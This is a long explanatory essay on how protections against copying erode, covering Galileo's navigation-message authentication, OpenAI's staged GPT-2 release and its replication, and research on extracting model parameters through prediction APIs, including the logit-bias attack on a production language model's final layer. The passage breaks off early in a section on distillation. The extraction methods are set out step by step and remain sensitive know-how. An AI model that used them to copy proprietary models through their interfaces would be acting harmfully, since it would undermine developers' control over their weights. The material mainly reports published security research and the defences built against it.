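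The simplest way to do this would be to put the same secret key in every receiver, but then anyone who extracted it from one could forge signals for all the others. OSNMA avoids this by releasing its keys late. The operator prepares a chain of keys with a one-way function $F$, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. It starts from the last key and works backwards:

$$K_{i-1} = F(K_i).$$

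The operator signs the first key, $K_0$, so that receivers can verify it with a public key. The satellites then use the keys in the opposite order, from $K_1$ onwards. In period $i$, a satellite sends its data with a short tag calculated from the data and the still-secret $K_i$, and releases $K_i$ a little later. The receiver applies $F$ to check that $K_i$ belongs to the chain and recalculates the tag to check the data.

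A forger can use $K_i$ as soon as it is public, but by then receivers no longer accept new messages tagged with it, and the forger can't work out $K_{i+1}$ from it. The receiver therefore needs a rough idea of the time from another source. Otherwise a forger could use old keys and make the receiver believe that the time was earlier than it was. Every key becomes public, so users don't have to store any secrets, as noted in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* by EUSPA, the EU agency that operates Galileo.

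OSNMA stops a forger from inventing navigation data, but it does not authenticate the arrival times the receiver uses to calculate distances. An attacker who receives genuine Galileo signals and rebroadcasts them also rebroadcasts genuine tags. In the equation above, the satellite positions $s_i$ are then correct but the distances $\rho_i$ are not. If every signal has the same extra delay, the receiver reports the position of the attacker's antenna, and its clock is wrong by the delay. The Volpe Center cited rebroadcasting in 2001 as an argument against relying on authentication bits. A further service will address the distance errors by authenticating a separate Galileo signal. Its critical elements are still being qualified, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

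GPS's civil signals don't have this protection. The RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025) notes that a US advisory board has recommended a similar service for receivers with an internet connection. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), Galileo also plans to broadcast authentication information for GPS navigation data.

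### The wait for new receivers

Satellite operators change their signals slowly, because billions of existing receivers depend on them. Humphreys and colleagues quote an experienced observer's remark that "signal definition inertia is enormous". The first plans for OSNMA date from 2013. Public testing began in November 2021, and the service became operational on 24 July 2025.

Receivers also have to support OSNMA. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that supports it. By itself, a rule for new vehicles reaches the whole fleet only as operators replace old ones. Aviation is further behind. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* describes the work to add OSNMA to standards for civil aviation receivers as the first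 step towards adoption.

The protection period $x$ in Mosca's inequality is close to zero for civil GPS, because a receiver needs a trustworthy position only at the moment of use. Receivers are therefore protected only if the replacement time $y$ is shorter than the time $z$ until attackers can forge the signal. Counting from the Volpe Center's warning in 2001, $z$ was at most seven years for a small team of skilled engineers and 17 for someone with $223. The replacement took 24 years to become available, and most of the world's receivers have yet to adopt it.

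## GPT-2 and the decision to delay its release

OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, withheld a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 to gain time, though far less than the 24 years it took to add authentication to a civil navigation signal. It promised to discuss the decision publicly again after six months.

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could stay coherent for a page or more, although even on popular topics only about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It therefore withheld the weights of the three larger versions,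 the training data and the training code. It published the weights of the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave the number as 117 million), and a paper about the model.

### Who could rebuild it, and who would publish it

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it acknowledged that some people had "the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It expected the restricted release to limit which organisations might do so at first, and to give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI was judging others' willingness as well as their ability, because a laboratory that could rebuild the model might choose not to publish it.

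The announcement gives no price for rebuilding the model. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, later estimated the original computing cost at about $43,000, based on 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. He took the figures from a forum thread and a model card, so the total is approximate. Many companies and some university groups could have afforded that. Know-how was probably harder to get, since OpenAI had kept the code and data to itself.

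Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, divided possible attackers into three tiers:

- People with little skill and few resources, who might act out of ideology or curiosity.
- People with moderate programming skills and resources, who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool.
- "Advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor.

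OpenAI thought the delay would mainly affect adversaries in the lower two tiers. It considered states and similar groups the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, but it couldn't devote significant resources to fighting them.

A moderately skilled spammer probably couldn't have trained GPT-2 in 2019, but could easily have run a copy that someone else had published. The delay therefore protected against the lower tiers only as long as no capable group put its own version online. One such release would be enough to give everyone else access, as with a published attack on a smartcard.

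Solaiman and colleagues admit that before the announcement, OpenAI didn't know whether other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems, or how soon. Even afterwards, it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got.

### Nine months of releases

In May 2019 OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, after concluding that many groups could already train something about as capable. It also announced a *staged release*, in which it would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next. Meanwhile it shared the two largest versions with selected partners. The standard partner agreement prohibited them from passing the model on.

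The version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had, by its account, replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, although the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters.

Several of the groups OpenAI knew about were being cautious too. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles so that researchers can study how to detect them, and were releasing it in stages. The software company Hugging Face had decided not to publish some of its models. But Salesforce published CTRL, a large language model that is easier to steer than GPT-2, together with an analysis of the social effects of such models.

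OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter version in November, partly because it seemed to add little to what people already had. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of texts generated by different versions. The average score out of ten rose from 6.07 for the 355-million version to 6.72 for the 774-million one, but only to 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI acknowledged that other organisations had released larger language models since August, but it had kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

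### Two attempts by students

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy estimates that he spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Computing for the final training run would have been the main expense, but Google let him use a cluster of its AI chips for free through a research programme, without a rigorous application. The run took about a week on the cluster, which he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

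To compare language models, researchers often use *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts a text it hasn't seen. For a text of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model typically gave the right word a probability of about one in 20, so lower is better. With OpenAI's help, Leahy obtained these results, which he published in Leahy's *Addendum*:

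| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On LAMBADA, the original typically gave the right word a probability of about one in nine, and Leahy's model about one in 109. He thought his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had first assumed it was about as good as the original because he had used similar code and at least as much hardware. His own measurements were also faulty, partly because he had let training data into the test.

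Leahy believed he had found the faults in his training set-up and could easily fix them. But in the notes to his published code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he writes that he never matched the original's performance and doesn't know why. OpenAI hadn't disclosed every training setting, so he had to guess some of them. The missing details may have done more than the price of the chips to stop this one self-taught student from copying GPT-2.

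His mistake is also a reason for some caution about the "more than five groups" that OpenAI mentioned in August. OpenAI didn't publish how well those groups' models performed, and a model can match GPT-2's size without matching its quality.

The second attempt was more successful. In August 2019 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Brown University. They reported perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets they tried. This is their own assessment, and they had repeatedly failed to get details of OpenAI's evaluation method. Google again provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

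Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students who had never worked on language models, and they presented this as proof that a great many people could rebuild GPT-2. Their result is strong evidence that the task didn't require specialists. But it is weaker evidence of what a spammer could do, because the students had two co-authors at Brown, free computing, and code from the Grover project to adapt. They also kept most of Grover's training settings, whereas Leahy had to work out many of his own. OpenAI could keep its own code private, but it could not control what the developers of similar models published.

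### The price since 2019

The cheapest reproduction of "GPT-2" in many accounts cost about $20, but it reproduced only the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. Willison (2024) explains in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that Karpathy's program could train this model in an hour and a half. OpenAI had published that model on the first day, so the $20 figure has no bearing on the delay.

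The price of reproducing the version that OpenAI withheld until November has also fallen a great deal. Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. He rented a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips for 24 hours at $28 an hour. His next project, nanochat, is a small open program for training a chatbot from scratch. In October 2025, Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that 12 hours on such a machine, which by then rented for about $24 an hour, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy needed only 3.04 hours, or $73, according to Willison (2026).

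The most recent record, from 14 March 2026, is 1.65 hours, according to the software directory RepoPilot. The software company Apidog puts its price at $48, but at $24 an hour, 1.65 hours would cost about $40.

| Date | Training run | Time | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 168 hours | About $43,000 |
| 2019 | Brown University's copy | Not stated | About $50,000 |
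| 2024 | Karpathy's reproduction | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 12 hours | About $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 1.65 hours | $40 to $48 |

The price fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of about 590. Since $590^{1/7} \approx 2.5$, it fell on average by a factor of 2.5 a year, or by half every nine months. When Blaze and colleagues chose key lengths, they assumed the price of computing would fall half as fast. Using the March 2026 record instead gives a factor of 2.6 or 2.7 a year.

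Most of the recent part of this fall came from shorter training time rather than cheaper chips. Karpathy used a machine with eight H100s in both 2024 and January 2026, and its rental price fell by only a seventh over that period. The training time fell by a factor of eight, mainly because of better methods and data. The goal had also become easier, because the 2024 run trained a model of GPT-2's full size, while a nanochat model can be different and only has to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Participants in nanochat compete to reach that score as quickly as possible, which encourages them to improve whatever CORE rewards. The resulting model is therefore a functional copy of GPT-2 by one particular measure, and it may not write fake news as convincingly as GPT-2 did, which was OpenAI's concern.

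All these prices leave out labour. At $100 an hour, the rate that the GPS researchers assumed for their own programming, Leahy's 200 hours would be worth $20,000, at least 20 times what he spent. In an online forum discussion started by a user called furrypony2718, another participant guessed that the people who developed the original GPT-2 had cost at least ten times as much as the computing. The participant also pointed out that Karpathy had reproduced the model but not the research behind it, which required many experiments to find out what worked. furrypony2718 replied that the figures were meant to show the eventual cost of a technology rather than the cost of developing it first.

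Someone who wants a GPT-2 today can also avoid most of that labour, because Karpathy's program is public and only about 1,000 lines long. However, applying the same yearly fall to the most capable models of 2026 would be risky. Another commenter in the discussion noted that training on one machine is far easier than training on thousands, where communication between machines becomes a bottleneck and chips often fail.

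### Whether the delay worked

The argument that the delay failed rests mainly on the dates. Two Brown University students published a full-size copy of GPT-2 six months after the announcement, and OpenAI waited almost three more months to publish the original. During those months, the restriction can't have done much to stop a moderately skilled spammer, who could download the students' copy.

Cohen also thought the delay did harm. He told MIT Technology Review that it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for identifying the text they generate. OpenAI's results partly contradict him. Its most accurate detector used RoBERTa, an unrelated model that doesn't generate text, and outperformed detectors of the same size based on GPT-2. In May OpenAI had also published about 250,000 samples from each version in each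 of two settings, so outside researchers could train detectors without the weights.

But samples alone weren't enough for every purpose. An attacker could train GPT-2 further on a particular kind of text, such as product reviews, to make its output harder to recognise. In one of OpenAI's tests, this reduced a detector's accuracy from 83–85% to 76%. Researchers couldn't run such tests on the larger versions without their weights, so Cohen's criticism is more convincing here.

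Defenders of the delay can say that OpenAI only wanted some time, and got it. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment" for the discussion it started. Leahy decided against publishing his model after talking with other researchers, and released it only once OpenAI had published the original. That is fairly good evidence that the restriction made people less willing to release similar models even when they were able to, but a criminal would probably be harder to persuade.

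This defence relies somewhat on hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI said it was not releasing the trained model and gave no release date. It announced the staged plan only in May. But in February it had written about limiting who would initially reproduce the model, so it clearly expected the protection to be temporary. Gokaslan and colleagues were attacking a stronger claim when they wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. Their success in replicating it didn't disprove OpenAI's weaker claim, but that claim was too vague to test properly because OpenAI didn't specify how long the delay had to last or how many groups had to hold back.

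Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the delay would give researchers time to find ways to reduce misuse and the public time to become more sceptical about what they read. OpenAI's first simple detector, from May, was 74% accurate on the largest version's output when the model chose freely among possible next words, compared with 50% for guessing. When the delay ended in November, a newer detector was about 95% accurate. OpenAI still considered this too low for use on its own, and had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99% accuracy. If one text in 100 is machine-written and a detector is wrong about 5% of texts of either kind, then among 10,000 texts it would correctly flag 95 but also flag 495 written by humans, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

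It is doubtful that the delay prevented any misuse. OpenAI monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment, and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had the skills or plans to do it. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse, although a full-size copy had been available since August. These observations don't rule out misuse, because three months is a short time and skilled groups don't plan in public. But they do suggest that the work needed to get consistently convincing text from the model held amateurs back more than lack of access did.

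Falling prices hardly mattered during the delay either. At the average rate of decline since 2019, nine months would only have halved the cost of a copy, from $43,000 to a little over $20,000. Other people's code and free computing from Google made a much bigger difference. Over a longer period, falling prices would have been decisive, because by 2024 a hobbyist with $700 could have trained a copy even if OpenAI had kept GPT-2 private and nobody else had published one.

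Staged release can also fail because someone leaks the weights. Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that in 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. She also found that developers had increasingly restricted access to their language models since GPT-2. OpenAI first offered GPT-3, its next language model, only through an interface that let customers send queries while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. Anthropic continued the practice of restricting access in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

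## Recovering a model's parameters through its public interface

Developers who sell access to a model but keep its weights on their own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, assume that customers can't work out the weights from the model's answers. Anyone with an account and some money can try. Researchers have used this kind of attack, called model extraction, to recover small models completely and to recover one layer of each of two commercial language models. Nobody has publicly recovered a complete production language model this way.

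Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave a general reason to doubt that a public interface protects a model's parameters. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers whose keys stay secret when an attacker can choose the inputs and study the outputs. The people who design neural networks aim for accuracy and don't consider such attacks, so it would be "deeply surprising" if networks resisted them.

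### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

In 2016 several companies trained models on data that customers uploaded and answered queries to those models. Google and a smaller service, BigML, let a model's owner charge other people for predictions. Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Neither Google nor Amazon let anyone download a model.

Many of these models were *logistic regressions*, which estimate the probability of a "yes" answer, for example to whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ and converts the sum into a probability:

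$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta)}}.$$

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who sees the exact probability can undo the last step:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta.$$

The attacker chose the inputs and has read $p$, so the only unknowns are the $d$ weights and $\beta$, and the equation is linear in them. Answers to $d + 1$ independent queries therefore give $d + 1$ linear equations with exactly one solution.

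For example, a logistic regression model with two inputs might have secret parameters $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. For the inputs $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, it returns probabilities of about 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. The log-odds of these probabilities, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first log-odds value is $\beta$, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1.

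On the researchers' own test models, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's price. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much training data the owner used. Against Amazon's live service, the attack copied a larger model that recognised handwritten digits, using 650 queries that took 70 seconds and cost $0.07. The copy agreed with the original on every input the researchers tested. They had trained the original in their own account, but the attack used only what the service offered to everyone.

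The attack depends heavily on how precise the answers are. If the service in the example rounded to two decimal places, the second equation would give 2.44 instead of 2.5. If it returned only "yes" or "no", the attacker would have no equations to solve, but could still search for inputs where the answer flips, which are useful because the weighted sum is zero there. For the test models, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as before. Those queries would cost about $1 at Google's price, so the theft would still have been cheap if the probabilities were hidden.

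The judgement was wrong from the start for these services, since the attack needed only school algebra and an account. Tramèr and colleagues also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Its equations aren't linear, so they had to search for parameter values that fitted the network's answers. With 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test data.

### Finding where a small neural network bends

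Later researchers recovered neural networks' weights more precisely by exploiting ReLU neurons, whose output stays at zero for negative inputs and then rises in a straight line. A network with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between the input and the output) adds up the weighted outputs of many such neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i) + c.$$

If the attacker changes the input gradually, the output changes linearly until a neuron switches on or off. When neuron $i$ switches, the output's slope along input $j$ changes by $a_i w_{ij}$, up to sign.

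Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 3 and 6 and an outgoing weight of 2. The slope changes by 6 along the first input and 12 along the second. The attacker can't tell how much of the 6 comes from the incoming weight, but learns that the second incoming weight is twice the first. That ratio is enough for a functional copy, because the outgoing weight can make up for any difference in scale. The attacker repeats this for every neuron, uses a few more queries to find the signs, and then solves a set of linear equations for the output layer.

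Jagielski and colleagues used this method to recover networks that classify handwritten digits. A network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same answer as the original on all 10,000 test images. One with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy differed from the original on two images. About one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong, and these errors affected larger networks more. After adding a training step to correct them, they reached 99.31% agreement on a network with 400,000 parameters.

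Deeper networks are harder to recover because the attacker doesn't directly control the second layer's input. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered one layer at a time. Once they knew the first layer, they could calculate its output for any input and treat that as the input to the next. They recovered a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters in about 370,000 queries, and one with a single hidden layer and 100,480 parameters in about three million. The attack on the larger network took less than an hour. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, three million queries would cost about $300.

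The attack assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and saw the complete output of calculations done in 64-bit arithmetic. No ordinary service offered this access. The precision matters because the attacker finds slopes by comparing the outputs for nearly identical inputs, and rounding can hide the difference. The attack also relied on the network using ReLU neurons, which the researchers considered the only fundamental assumption.

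The method also needed computing time that could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a method whose computing time grows only as a power of the network's size. It reports an attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million parameters, using techniques that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. The largest GPT-2 has about 1,250 times as many parameters.

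### Attacks that see only the final label

Jagielski and colleagues acknowledged that a service could defeat their attack by adding noise to its scores, hiding some of them or returning only the label. For neural networks, the label-only defence held in theory for about five years.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first attack that can, in theory, produce a functionally equivalent copy from labels alone. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) described the earlier demonstrations as limited to tiny networks with at most four neurons. Both descriptions can be true because a network with few neurons has many parameters if its input is wide enough. Four neurons that each take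 25,000 inputs have 100,000 weights in total. The number of neurons is therefore a better guide to the difficulty of these attacks than the number of parameters.

The second attack runs in polynomial time and uses the borders between labels. In a ReLU network, the border between inputs labelled "cat" and those labelled "dog" consists of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who sees only labels, not scores, can therefore get information about the weights from the border's shape.

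Ito, Miura and Todo objected in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that the attack doesn't always run in polynomial time. A neuron that is almost always active rarely causes a bend, so an attacker may need an enormous number of queries to find such a bend, and a single such neuron can block the attack. They proposed a remedy that uses the neuron's effects on later layers. In 2026 they followed up with *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The same year, another group took an algebraic approach in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*.

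Researchers are removing other assumptions too. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require the attacker to know the network's design. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) attacks a defence that developers apply during training. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to a variant of the ReLU neuron that lets part of a negative value through.

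But the targets have remained small. The digit-reading networks in the PReLU experiments had at most 39,351 parameters, and extracting them took between 2.4 and 4.1 million queries. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks still rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on small or simple networks. The attacks failed on the study's larger image models, which used 16-bit arithmetic. Developers use low precision to save memory and time, but here it also happened to give some protection against extraction.

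### The last layer of a language model

These attacks don't carry over to commercial language models. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount to measure how the output changes, the models contain components that the attacks can't handle, and the outputs have limited precision. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the network's output layer rather than its input layer.

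To choose the next word, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, the *hidden vector* $g$. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ to give a score for each of the $l$ words in its vocabulary:

$$s = W g.$$

A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The "words" are tokens, which can be fragments of words. The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the length $h$ of the hidden vector. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, $l$ is 32,000 while $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192. A list of 32,000 scores therefore contains at most 8,192 independent numbers, and the attack exploits this redundancy.

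A toy model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden vector of two numbers. Its hidden vectors for three prompts are $(2, 1)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(4, 7)$. The attacker can see the scores but not the hidden vectors or the second column of this table.

| Word | Row of $W$ (secret) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 11 |
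| runs | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| the | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The attacker looks for numbers $a$ and $b$ such that $a$ times the first score list plus $b$ times the second equals the third. The scores for "cat" and "dog" require $2a + b = 4$ and $a + 3b = 7$, so $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. These values correctly predict the other three scores, 11, 1 and 10. The same would happen with any further prompt, because every hidden vector is a combination of the first two. The attacker concludes that $h = 2$. If $h$ had been 3, the prediction would usually have failed.

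The first two score lists, placed side by side, also form a version of $W$. Its rows are $(2, 1)$, $(1, 3)$, $(3, 4)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(0, 5)$. They aren't the secret rows, but the relations between them are the same: in both versions the row for "fish" is the sum of those for "cat" and "dog". In general the attacker obtains

$$\tilde{W} = W G,$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix, here the one whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The scores can't reveal $G$, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}g$ produces exactly the same ones. Mathematicians call this recovery up to a linear change of coordinates.

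In a real model, rounding makes every new list of scores slightly different from a combination of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the number of independent directions after which the remaining variation suddenly drops to the size of rounding errors. They tested this on six public models, and for five of them their estimate of the hidden dimension was off by at most one. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

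### What the attack cost and what it missed

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely words. Its *logit bias* setting also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 chosen words, for instance to make the model avoid a term. An attacker can raise an unlikely word's score by a known amount to bring it into the top five, then compare it with a word whose score hasn't changed and subtract the known amount. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every score relative to the comparison word, which is enough for the attack.

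OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the hidden dimensions were correct:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

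Finding the dimension costs less than recovering $W$ because it requires scores for only slightly more than $h$ words, rather than the whole vocabulary. Recovering all of $W$ for both ada and babbage cost $16 in total. The researchers didn't recover $W$ for the other three models, to keep the weights secure.

OpenAI asked one research group not to publish the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the same weakness independently, estimated the dimension at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and put the cost of finding it at under $1,000. If two academic groups noticed the weakness at about the same time, a third party could have used it earlier without telling anyone.

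The attack recovers only a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, $W$ would have 131 million entries (32,000 by 4,096), or about 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. A thief couldn't generate a sentence with $W$ alone, because the other layers turn the text into a hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered.

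They did suggest how an attacker might find $G$. Developers often store weights as coarse 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, and only one of the possible versions $WG$ would consist entirely of such numbers. Finding that version is computationally very hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

Later work hasn't shown how to recover a complete large language model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that complete recovery "remains impractical for billion-parameter models". *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how queries could reveal the weights of attention, the component that relates the words of a text to one another. An attack on deeper layers would need this kind of result, but this one applies to a simplified setting, and the paper's impact statement says it expects no immediate consequences. The judgement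 that complete recovery is impractical therefore rests on the lack of a known method, since no theorem rules one out for the models that companies sell.

### Narrowing the interface

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack and before the paper appeared. A company that runs its own interface can remove a setting quickly, although customers who use that setting will notice.

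The simplest defence is to remove logit bias, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as forcing answers into a fixed format. A list of forbidden words would serve some of these purposes without revealing scores. Another option is to offer logit bias and probabilities, but never in the same query. An attacker could still use logit bias alone, adjusting the biases until the model switches from one word to another, but this costs about ten times as much, or about $40 instead of $4 for ada. The defence therefore gives small models little protection, though it might deter someone who would have to pay $80,000 to attack gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

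A developer can also mislead the attacker about the model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 and fed them random noise, too weak to noticeably change the model's answers. The model then appeared to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768.

The restrictions were only partial at first. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still offered logit bias and the probability of the most likely word. An attacker could use these to work out other words' scores, but needed several queries for each one. By July 2026 the major providers had removed or restricted logit bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents NightVision, a method for learning about a model through these more restricted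 interfaces. NightVision estimates the hidden dimension from the model's answers. It then estimates the number of layers and the total number of parameters from response times, because a deeper or wider model takes longer to process a long prompt. It doesn't recover any of the model's weights.

Carlini and colleagues explicitly assumed that the attacker learned nothing from response times. A provider that hides every score may therefore still reveal the size of its model unless it also disguises those times.

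Where logit bias remains available, rounding errors can reveal the absolute scores a model gives to words. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic an attacker can learn only the differences between scores. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. A small bias may therefore change a score just below 16 but be lost to rounding just above it. Chen and Gong (2026) used this effect in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* to recover the absolute scores of two words in at most 52 queries, seeing only which word the model chose. They ran the full attack on a small public model, Qwen3-0.6B, in three widely used programs for serving language models, and it succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each.

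Subtracting the largest score from all the others before adding the bias closes this leak with almost no downside, though the attacker can still learn the differences between scores.

A developer can also accidentally invalidate a judgement about who can copy a model by adding a convenient setting to its interface, even if attackers have learned nothing new. Removing the setting later doesn't protect information that attackers have already collected. Anyone who stored enough score lists from ada while the old interface was available can still calculate its last layer, because changing the interface didn't change the weights. To attack a new model with different weights, they would have to collect new lists.

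Narrow interfaces also make it harder for honest customers to check that a provider hasn't quietly replaced a model with a cheaper one, a problem that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers. Customers could compare the model's hidden dimension with the one they expect, but only if the interface reveals enough scores, and such methods often take too many queries for routine use.

None of these restrictions stops a rival who only needs a functional copy, because the rival can train another model on the text of the answers, which the provider can't withhold from paying customers.

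## Distillation of frontier models by rival developers

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student is at best a functional copy of the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A rival can do the same with someone else's model, although American AI companies forbid this in their terms of use.

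Opinion has changed twice on whether distillation is a practical way to copy a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models of its day. In early 2023, imitation looked cheap and effective. Later that year, careful tests suggested that it copied a model's style much better than its ability. By September 2026, US government agencies were calling distillation the core of how Chinese companies develop their models.

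### How distillation works

The rival first chooses prompts. They can come from public collections of questions, from real users' conversations, or from another model that writes thousands of variations on a few examples. The student model mainly improves at whatever the prompts cover.

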